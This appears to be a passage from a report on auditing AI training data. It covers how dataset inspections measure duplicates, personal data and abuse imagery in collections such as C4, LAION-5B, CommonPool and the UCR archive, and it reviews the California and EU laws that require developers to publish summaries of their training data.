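The choice of datasets matters just as much. Bandy and Vincent picked BookCorpus because it was widely used and had little documentation, so it was a likely place to find errors. Mahari and colleagues picked popular fine-tuning collections, in which people had repeatedly repackaged other people's data, with a chance of miscopying the licence each time. A laboratory that records 50 speakers and publishes the dataset itself would have fewer opportunities to make that mistake, though it might make others.

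The researchers also checked only what they could test by counting files, reading licences or comparing translation scores. None of them compared a statement about consent or pay with signed forms or payment records, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate for those statements. The closest figure comes from Xiang and colleagues, who rejected a fifth of the images that vendors delivered for FHIBE because of problems with consent or copyright forms. But they were inspecting the images as a buyer, before publication, so the figure doesn't show how often published statements about consent are false.

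An auditor can estimate an error rate for one audit by checking a random sample of its positive answers. If 3 of 50 statements were wrong, the estimate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%. That interval is wide, but the estimate is specific to the datasets and questions in that audit. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each type of statement, because 50 correct file counts would not show whether anyone paid the annotators.

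## What inspecting the data shows and what it cannot show

Bandy and Vincent opened the BookCorpus files, counted the books and found far fewer than the dataset's makers had reported. Direct inspection like this means examining the records themselves by counting, searching, running classifiers or reading a sample. An auditor who does this doesn't have to trust the makers about what a dataset contains, and makers who collect text or images from the web often don't know either. But much of what an auditor wants to know about people, such as whether they consented and what they earned, leaves few traces in the records.

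### How to examine billions of records

The simplest methods are counting and search, and *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for both. To count, a program splits all the records among many processors and adds up the results, such as the number of documents from each website. To search, it first builds an index of which documents contain each word. It can then answer queries without rereading the whole collection, but the auditor still has to think of the right words to search for.

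A program can find duplicates by hashing each record and looking for repeated hashes. This is fast but finds only exact copies.

Auditors can also compare hashes with a list of known material, such as illegal images that child protection organisations have already identified. Cryptographic hashes again find only exact copies, but a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a resized image. Neither kind can detect an image that isn't on the list.

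Classifiers can find new material. They are models that learn from labelled examples to predict whether a record is, say, toxic, and their errors matter most when the content is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,900 documents, of which only 900 (8%) are harmful. To correct the count, the auditor needs two more figures:

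true number = number flagged × precision / recall

When a classifier flags records for a property such as harmful content, its precision is the share of flagged records that really have the property. Its recall is the share of records with the property that it flags. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading some of the flagged records. Recall is much harder to estimate, because reviewers would have to find the harmful records among the unflagged ones.

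*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) applied a safety classifier to 1.15 trillion tokens from Dolma 3, a collection of training text. The classifier rated 4.7% of the distinct documents as harmful. A check of flagged documents found low precision, and no one checked the documents below the threshold, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Some wrong flags probably do little damage when the purpose is to select documents for training, as it was here, but an auditor could not report 4.7% as the rate of harmful content.

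### What a clean sample rules out

People can judge context better than these tools, but they have time to read only a sample. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find nothing harmful. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. With 95% confidence, the reviewers can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of records read.)

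In a very large dataset, a clean sample can miss many harmful entries. LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned images, had more than 5.85 billion entries, according to the *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (2023) by LAION, the non-profit that made it. A clean random sample of 3,000 would be compatible with up to about 5.85 million harmful entries in the full dataset. LAION later matched 2,236 of the links to lists of suspected child abuse images. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 entries would have had about a 0.1% chance of including one, and reviewers would have needed to sample about 7.8 million entries for a 95% chance.

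Random samples work well for common properties. If 30 of 3,000 sampled records were harmful, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. To find content that is rare but serious, auditors have to look where it is most likely to be. They will find more cases that way, but they can't use the share of harmful records in that search to estimate the rate in the whole dataset.

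### What researchers found in text collections

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, an early study of C4, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) inspected the web text that C4's makers had filtered with a public list of obscene words. C4 has about 365 million documents from April 2019. Google's patent search supplied more of the text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations. C4 also contained between 2% and 25% of the reference answers from each of five test sets for text generation, so a model trained on C4 could do well on those items by memorizing the answers.

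To study what C4's word filter had removed, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version of 395 million documents that had not gone through the filter. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters covered topics such as medicine, science and law. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Nobody could have learned this from the released files alone. Dodge and colleagues also needed the makers' account of the filter, as well as the text from before it was applied. Running the makers' scripts to recreate C4 costs thousands of dollars.

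The dialect figures come from a model trained on tweets with known locations and on US census categories. They show which tweets a document resembles, not who wrote it. Dodge and colleagues chose this measure because they considered determining the writers' identities infeasible and ethically questionable.

Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten text collections, including RedPajama, The Pile and C4, using the same tools throughout so that the results can be compared. About half the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates. In The Pile, more than 60% were, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. C4 had no exact duplicates because its makers had removed them, but it did have groups of near-identical pages generated from templates. The researchers noticed these pages because unusually many documents had exactly the same length.

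A duplicate count depends on what the auditor compares. In LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, 1.25 billion of the 2.32 billion captions (54%) had an exact copy. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) cites an analysis that found nearly 30% of the images were duplicates. Both figures can be right, since many different images can have the same caption. The most common caption, "Front Cover", appeared a million times.

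To find personal data, Elazar and colleagues searched for text that looked like an email address, phone number or IP address, then checked 100 matches of each kind in each collection. In C4, 99 of the 100 email matches were genuine. In LAION-2B-en, only 7 of the 100 phone matches were genuine, so an auditor who reported the raw matches would have overstated the count about fourteenfold. The largest collection, mC4-en, had an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. These checks measure precision but not recall, so they don't show how many numbers in unusual formats the search missed.

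### Searching for abuse images in LAION

Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, inspected LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. Birhane (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, then found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger LAION-2B than in LAION-400M. Filtering by a score calculated only from the images also left harmful captions in place. A true statement that the makers had filtered out unsafe content could therefore still mislead readers about the captions.

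None of this measured how much child sexual abuse material (CSAM) the datasets contained. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for it in LAION-5B. In an interview that Hendrix (2023) published as *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described the method:

1. An outside party supplied a sample that it thought was suspicious. PhotoDNA found no matches in it.
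2. The researchers selected entries more likely to be abusive, using caption keywords and the dataset's own scores for unsafe content, and submitted these to PhotoDNA.
3. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which was legally able to look at the images and confirm what they were.
4. They used the confirmed images to find similar entries. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which they checked with PhotoDNA and with a classifier for unknown material.
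5. They compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list from a US child protection organisation.

The study found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, as 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). If the researchers had stopped after the first sample, they would have had nothing to report. Checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years at PhotoDNA's default limit of about five queries a second.

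The total is a minimum. About 30% of the links the researchers checked were already dead, and Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what they found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and worked with child protection organisations on a cleaned version. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) describes how it compared the entries with 16.2 million hashes from two such organisations and with a further list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, and about 5.5 billion pairs remained after further filtering. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of those links were probably dead.

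That is an upper bound only for material on the lists. LAION's own figures show that the organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089, or nearly half, matched only Thiel's list. One likely reason is that PhotoDNA can recognise altered copies, whereas LAION matched exact hashes. LAION accurately describes the new version as free of "known" links, but a coder who recorded only that the makers had removed abuse images would omit that the claim covers only known links.

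### Measuring personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool, released in 2023, has 12.8 billion links to images with captions. Its datasheet, in *DataComp* (2023), warns that the dataset is "highly likely" to contain sensitive data and that the face-blurring software could fail. An auditor would learn from the datasheet that there was a privacy problem, but not how big it was.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, used a random 0.1% of the DataComp CommonPool dataset, or 12.8 million entries, to estimate how many résumés it contains. They used software to read the text in the images and searched it for words such as "curriculum vitae". They could download 3,634 of the matching images, and 805 remained after they discarded illegible, fake and irrelevant documents. They then looked online for the people named and counted the 168 résumés that matched a profile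 or news article on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. Scaling this count to the full dataset gives a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés.

The final number is a minimum count of real people's résumés, because the last test excluded anyone without a public profile. The search words and the text-reading software will also have missed some documents. A sample of 3,000 entries would have had only about a 4% chance of containing any of the 168 confirmed résumés.

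To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random entries. It found faces in 1,445 images where the makers' detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and confirmed human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes. This implies that 100 to 119 million images in CommonPool show a face that the default download doesn't blur, although most of these faces are very small. Both detectors may have missed others. The makers had already published a test in which their detector missed about 9% of faces, so a careful reader could have predicted that some faces would be left unblurred, but not how many images would be affected.

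Inspecting the images reveals little about consent. An image file doesn't record who uploaded it or why, and someone who posts a résumé to find work has not agreed to its use in training AI. Hong and colleagues traced one document with a US Social Security number to a social media account in the person's own name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, where it would have stayed even if the person had deleted the original.

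Inspecting a dataset gives more evidence of whether websites consent to the use of their images than of whether the people pictured do. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. In 19% of those failures, or about 4% of all links, the site refused access, which the researchers interpret as the host rejecting consent. However, a host's refusal doesn't show whether the person in the photograph consented, and the same links had worked when the makers built the dataset.

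### An audit that needed both kinds of evidence

Researchers use the 128 datasets in the UCR archive to compare methods for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart recordings or daily electricity use. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) asked whether each dataset's task matches a prediction somebody needs, and whether its test set is independent of its training set.

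They traced every dataset from the original study, through the choice of labels, to the division into training and test data. They also tagged each value in the audit with the kind of evidence behind it:

- **Source text:** a passage in the original study, the archive's own documentation or the donor's.
- **Shipped data:** a property that the researchers computed from the archive's files.
- **Inference:** a conclusion they drew from the texts or the files.
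- **Intended deployment:** an inference about how someone would use a model, for instance on new patients or on new recordings of familiar ones.

The tags show readers where to look to check a finding. If the auditors couldn't answer a question from the sources, they recorded "unknown" or "undocumented" and noted what was missing.

The source papers were essential for judging the tasks. By comparing them with the archive's labels, Swelam and colleagues found 52 datasets with artificial tasks, five of which belong to two of these groups:

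| How the task arose | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The archive used a detail of the recording as the label | 13 | In which half of the year did this electricity demand occur? |
| The archive used the source of the recording as the label | 14 | Which of 52 pigs produced this airway pressure? |
| The archive replaced the original task or invented one | 13 | Which gesture is this? (The original study wanted to identify the person.) |
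| Researchers simulated or staged the data to demonstrate a method | 17 | Is this actor drawing a gun or pointing? |

The pig recordings come from a study of whether airway pressure could reveal bleeding. In the archive, the task is instead to identify which pig each recording came from. Someone with only the files would see pressure curves in 52 classes and could not tell that the original question was medical.

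The auditors had to inspect the files to find duplicates. They hashed every series and found that 17 datasets had at least one test series identical to a training series. In PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, 67 of the 180 test series (37%) were identical to a training series. Swelam and colleagues know of no earlier systematic check for duplicates, so reading more papers would not have revealed them.

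A classifier can label duplicates correctly from memory, but the effect varied by dataset. In Crop, where 16% of the test series were copies, a standard classifier got 99% of the copies right and 72% of the rest. In PowerCons it got 100% and 99%, so the copies hardly changed the score. In ElectricDevices it got only 37% of the copies right, because some identical series had conflicting labels.

Another 24 datasets had no exact copies, but their training and test sets shared a source in a way that didn't suit the task. In one dataset of hand movements, all five people appear in both sets, so the score doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a new person's movements. Including the 17 with duplicates, 41 datasets had a leak between training and test data.

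For 65 datasets, the auditors couldn't tell whether the training and test data shared sources. ACSF1, a dataset of household appliances, is one example. Its split into 100 training and 100 test series matches a protocol in the source study that tests the training appliances again in a later session. But the length of the series doesn't match the sessions that the study describes, and the archive doesn't name the protocol, so the test appliances might be the same ones or new ones. Some of the 65 datasets may share sources, so 41 is a minimum for the number that do. Only seven of the 128 datasets had clearly separate sources.

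Swelam and colleagues rightly do not pass a dataset on independence when the information is missing. They are more lenient about tasks, counting four datasets as having real tasks even though the task or label is undocumented. Whether a task is artificial is also partly a judgement, and they accept that the archive is still reasonable for comparing algorithms.

One AI agent drafted each record, another checked the quotations against the sources, two more derived the verdicts again, and another reconciled them. The researchers decided the cases where the agents disagreed or had low confidence. This is a practical way to trace 128 histories, but it could miss an error that all the agents made. The researchers report no comparison with independent human coding.

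Dataset makers can combine background information with an inspection of the data before release. For the Dutch-language collection in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), the makers used both to decide whether to reject each source. They also generally planned to repeat high-risk sources less often in training.

### Which evidence suits which property

The right evidence depends on the property, and some properties need a third source.

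| Property | What documents can show | What the data can show | What needs a third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | What the makers say people agreed to, and the wording of the form | Occasional traces, such as a website's refusal | Whether people agreed and felt free to refuse: signed forms, interviews |
| Pay | The stated rate and how the makers set it | Almost nothing | What workers received: payment records, interviews |
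| Working conditions | Instructions, stated hours and warnings | How disturbing the material was | How the work was in practice: contracts, interviews |
| Purpose | Why people collected the records and chose the labels | Whether the labels suit the stated purpose | Reasons that nobody wrote down: interviews |
| Licence | The terms the makers set | Copyright notices and source addresses | Who owns the rights: contracts, rights holders |
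| Personal data | What the makers collected on purpose or tried to remove | Names, faces and numbers, with an estimate of how many | Whether a record describes a real person: public profiles, the person |
| Harmful content | Which filters the makers used | Confirmed cases and estimated rates | Whether an image is illegal: an organisation allowed to view it |
| Duplicates | Whether the makers repeated records on purpose | How many exact copies there are | Rarely anything |
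| Demographic make-up | What people reported about themselves | Dialects, place names and apparent age or sex | How people identify: the people themselves |

Evidence of consent in the data is mostly about websites. Elazar and colleagues found that many of the most common duplicates seemed to come from automatic messages that sites had sent to block the crawler. These messages are good evidence that some sites objected, but the lack of a message from other sites does not show that they agreed.

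Inspecting the data can reveal something about annotators' working conditions. A datasheet may state that annotators labelled "online comments", and an auditor who reads a sample will learn whether those comments were film reviews or threats. The sample won't show whether anyone warned the annotators or let them stop.

Auditors who inspect a dataset can most easily claim too much about its demographic make-up. Hong and colleagues used software to estimate the age and sex of people in photographs, but warn that these estimates may be unreliable. Place names in captions can also mislead. Nayeem and Rafiei counted the countries mentioned in the captions of five image collections. The United States was mentioned most often in four, but Iceland was mentioned most often in CC12M. They matched words without looking at the pictures, so an auditor should check a sample of those captions before concluding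 that the photographs show Iceland.

Choosing a different indicator can also reverse a result. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 text benchmarks for American and other conventions in spelling, dates, times and units. American forms made up the majority of matches in all 11, but without spelling they made up only 22.5% in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. In WinoGrande, only about 6% of the items contained any of these conventions, so its percentage of American forms describes a small part of the text.

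### Access, cost and harm

Inspecting a dataset requires access, which most developers of commercial models don't give. Thiel could study LAION-5B only because its makers had published it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that having access to source data is different from knowing how developers curate it. Anyone can download the web archive behind C4, but without the filters they can't tell which pages ended up in the dataset.

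If a dataset consists of links, some of its content can also become unavailable over time. Hong and colleagues downloaded about a fifth fewer images than the makers had in 2023, so an earlier user may have trained a model on images that no auditor can now see. Reports should therefore give the download date.

Reading a dataset's documents takes about an hour, while inspecting a large collection can require a lot of computing power. Elazar and colleagues used a machine with 224 processors and 882 gigabytes of memory, plus a separate cluster for searching. The safety classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* needed 579 hours of graphics processor time. Small datasets take much less computing power to check, and any laptop can hash 180 electricity records.

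Inspecting the data may also require people to view harmful material. For *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), people labelled passages from Dolma, and the researchers did not remove toxic, explicit or personal text beforehand. An auditor who hires reviewers for such work becomes responsible for their pay, warnings and support, which audits also ask dataset makers about. Matching hashes reduces the exposure. In *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory states that its researchers did not view abuse content. They also had a legal reason to rely on matching, since Thiel notes that US researchers are not allowed to search for such images themselves.

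An audit can also harm the people in the data. To confirm that résumés were real, Hong and colleagues had to look up the people named in them. They kept the images on a secure server, and they reworded the examples they described and added false details so that readers could not find the originals. Publishing labels carries a similar risk, because a list of the most personal passages in a collection would help anyone looking for them.

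If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 links to suspected abuse images, anyone with both versions of the dataset could have identified those links by comparing the two. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links that its filters had marked as likely to be unsafe, so a comparison doesn't reveal which of the removed links were among the 2,236.

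## Training data summaries required by law

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models, so they often have only what the developers publish. California and the European Union now require developers to publish a summary of that data. This could help auditors because developers can't omit a required answer merely to save space, which makes a missing answer more informative, and because the threat of a penalty should discourage false answers. How much it helps depends on what each law requires developers to disclose and whether anyone checks the answers.

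### What California requires

California's AB 2013, which passed in September 2024, applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. Civil Code section 3111 gave developers until 1 January 2026 to document their training data on their own websites. They must do so again before they offer Californians a new or substantially modified system. The duty covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022.

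The law firm Perkins Coie explains that a "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a system for public use. That includes companies that fine-tune someone else's model, as Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*. Small companies and developers of open-weight models get no general exemption, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

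The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least these twelve topics:

1. their sources or owners
2. how they serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, for which a range is enough
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
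7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed them, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer can address several of these topics with a single word. For a model trained on much of the web, the answers on copyright and personal information are almost certainly "yes", so an auditor would learn little from them. The topics do not include data subjects' consent or data workers' pay.

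The law exempts systems whose only purpose is either security and integrity or operating aircraft in national airspace. It also exempts national security, military and defence systems that only a federal entity can use.

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The law doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and as of January 2026 the Attorney General had issued no guidance. The first large developers to publish therefore had considerable influence over the standard. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other companies to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) described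 those two summaries as broad and without details of particular datasets.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three arguments:

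- **Trade secrets:** the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property.
- **Free speech:** the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak.
- **Vagueness:** developers can't tell what the law requires of them.

xAI's trade-secret argument against AB 2013 depends on how much detail the law demands. Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published very general summaries. If the state accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. In xAI's favor, the law also covers models released before it existed, when developers had more reason to expect secrecy.

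The outcome of the free-speech argument depends mostly on which test the courts apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual product information, which calls for a more lenient test. District Judge Jesus Bernal chose an intermediate test and refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

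The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, it had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions would remain open even if xAI lost. But Transformer warns in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten other disclosure laws, including New York's RAISE Act.

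California's lawyers argue that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This may well be the best way to save the law, but auditors can learn less from a summary if the law requires less detail. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite worry and asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

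### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. This requirement also covers open-source models. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025.

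The template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and describes the data in general terms, with the size of each type of content given as one of three very broad ranges. The second covers the sources of the data and requires much more detail for some than for others.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the rest |
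| Data licensed commercially from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data crawled from websites | The crawlers and how they behave, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which products |
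| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |
| Anything else, such as labels the provider commissioned | A description |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

The third part, on processing, covers how the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content. As in California, no question covers pay or whether data subjects consented.

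The Commission deliberately asks for less information about licensed data, reasoning that rights holders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That makes sense for a publisher that licenses its photographs, but the people pictured in them aren't parties to the contract and can't learn from the summary that it exists.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to request information, obtain access to models and require corrections since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the European Commission states that the office will supervise the summaries without checking whether particular works were in the training data.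 If a provider fills in every field plausibly, its answers may therefore never be compared with the data.

### One developer's two summaries

OpenAI has published summaries under both laws. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together, while its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, covers one model. An auditor can check both for the same information. The table notes where California's law doesn't require that information or requires only a general statement.

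| Question | California | EU, for GPT-6 Astra | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the sources? | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers, synthetic data | Similar groups; names Common Crawl, but no crawled websites | Whether OpenAI's crawler visited a site, from the site's own logs |
| Is there personal data? | No explicit statement, in Orr's reading | Filters "reduce" it; OpenAI may train on ChatGPT and Codex interactions | Whether users have a privacy setting |
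| Is there licensed data? | Data from "third parties" that OpenAI partners with | "Other", instead of yes or no | Partnerships that either side has announced |
| Did people consent? | The law doesn't ask | No mention of consent, only of opt-outs | Whether the opt-outs exist |
| What did data workers earn? | The law doesn't ask | No mention of pay | Nothing |
| How did OpenAI filter the data? | The law asks only whether and why | By quality, duplication and safety, with methods that "may include" matching hashes | Almost nothing |

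The EU summary is the more informative of the two, but in it OpenAI avoids some of the template's questions. The template has two boxes for licensed data, "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added a third, "Other", and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to content that isn't public, so a reader can't tell whether the company licensed any data for this model.

OpenAI is more evasive about domain names. The template calls for a list, with "example.com" showing the format, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The Commission's notice gives OpenAI some justification, because it also describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". But a novelist can't tell from the answer whether OpenAI crawled a particular fan-fiction site.

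A hurried coder could also misread the answers on user data. OpenAI answers "no" to the template's first question, on whether the provider trained on interactions with the model itself. It answers "yes" to the next question, about its other products, and names ChatGPT and Codex. A coder who recorded only the first answer would wrongly report that OpenAI hadn't used people's conversations.

The summary shows that users and websites could opt out, which is weaker evidence of consent than showing that they agreed. A coder using TEDI might still enter "yes" for the consent category, since an opt-out arguably answers the question about revoking consent, and one "yes" is enough for the category. The summary also mentions "experienced professionals" who created examples of office work, but doesn't state what they were paid.

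OpenAI's California and EU summaries give different start dates for its data. The California summary gives about 2018 as the start of data collection, according to Popular AI. The EU summary gives March 2013 to May 2026 as the period for crawled data, but OpenAI was founded in 2015. The earlier date may have a harmless explanation, such as an older archive that OpenAI obtained from someone else, but the EU template has a separate section for ready-made public crawls. An auditor should ask the company what the earlier date refers to.

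Other statements are too vague to disprove. The summary gives the latest date of collection by stating that OpenAI collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which would be true even if it had collected the rest afterwards. OpenAI ticks the highest size range, which has no upper limit, for all four types of content. The summary also applies its disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI can hardly know yet what data it will add for those releases, and the Commission requires an update when further training changes the answers.

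The statements about the crawler are easier to test. OpenAI publishes the crawler's identifier and IP addresses, so a website owner who has blocked it can check the site's logs for its visits. A visit after the block would count against the claim that the crawler follows such instructions. Finding none would be mildly reassuring, but the same pages could still have reached the model through Common Crawl or another dataset.

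### How developers have complied

Enforcement appears to have greatly affected whether developers publish summaries at all. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for EU summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had released new models after the duty began but offered only very brief descriptions of the data.

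By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. Providers are supposed to publish a summary by the day a model goes on the market, and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra a day early.

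The quality of the summaries has improved much less. To measure it, Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 questions about the template's fields and the document as a whole. They score each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and weight it by importance. They then average the results into a transparency grade, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which covers whether readers can find and understand it.

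In January they graded four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, was the best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data to train the model by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

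The August summaries averaged about a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't identify the version, so a rights holder couldn't look up which pages it contained. Some summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the researchers found a summary.

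One person graded each of the first five documents and a second checked the grades with the first, so the lack of disagreement is weak evidence that independent readers would agree. The researchers treated optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. Developers with little to disclose also get good grades. Bria, which reports training its image model only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little information about such data.

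The overall scores in the January study also don't match its stated method, a plain average of the section scores. SmolLM3, a model from Hugging Face, has a published usefulness score of 86%, but its section scores average about 70%. Bielik, a Polish model, has a published score of 71%, but its section scores average about 83%. The researchers may have weighted the sections in a way they didn't explain. With a plain average, Bielik would rank above SmolLM3 instead of well below it, while Apertus would still come first and Phi-4 last.

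Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, also found in December 2025 that training data remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the gaps were particularly large for how developers acquire data and what characteristics it has. Neither law had had much effect by then.

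### Whether the duty makes better evidence

Orr, who interviewed dataset makers with Crawford, thinks the existing summaries are vague and that more detail wouldn't be enough. A list of contents doesn't explain why a developer included something or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, outsiders don't know how large developers' crawlers select pages, although the selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. C4's makers disclosed their word filter, but its effects on particular dialects became clear only when Dodge and colleagues examined the removed pages.

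This objection is a good reason not to treat a summary as a full account of a dataset, but a less convincing reason not to ask for the contents. A photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her website doesn't need to know the company's reasons, and a list of domain names would help her considerably.

Developers have reasons to withhold such a list. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Naming a site may also help its owner sue for copyright infringement. In December 2025, a representative of OpenAI urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The argument about rivals has some force, because it is valuable to know which sources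 are worth collecting and cleaning. The risk of lawsuits is a much weaker reason for secrecy, because the EU wrote its disclosure duty partly to help rights holders enforce their rights.

Supporters of the laws reply that even a general summary is useful. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who could learn a dataset's source and collection dates and follow up on them. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, AI researchers argue that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions later used to evaluate a model, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, also supports the law. It argues in a brief, summarised in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that disclosure laws can reduce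 that control.

A false public statement now carries a legal risk, which supporters can say gives developers a reason to check their facts. But developers can also avoid that risk by writing something too vague to be false. For example, a claim that a filter "may include" hash matching would be hard to prove false. And if every developer reports using "publicly available data", that phrase can't help an auditor tell a careful developer from a careless one.

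Specific statements gain more from the legal duty. A single photographer with an unlicensed picture in the training set could refute Bria's claim to have used only licensed data. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. The judge replied that the likelihood of this "seems rather fanciful to me", as Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs could challenge Meta's answer because it contained a number, and the court had the power to demand a better answer.

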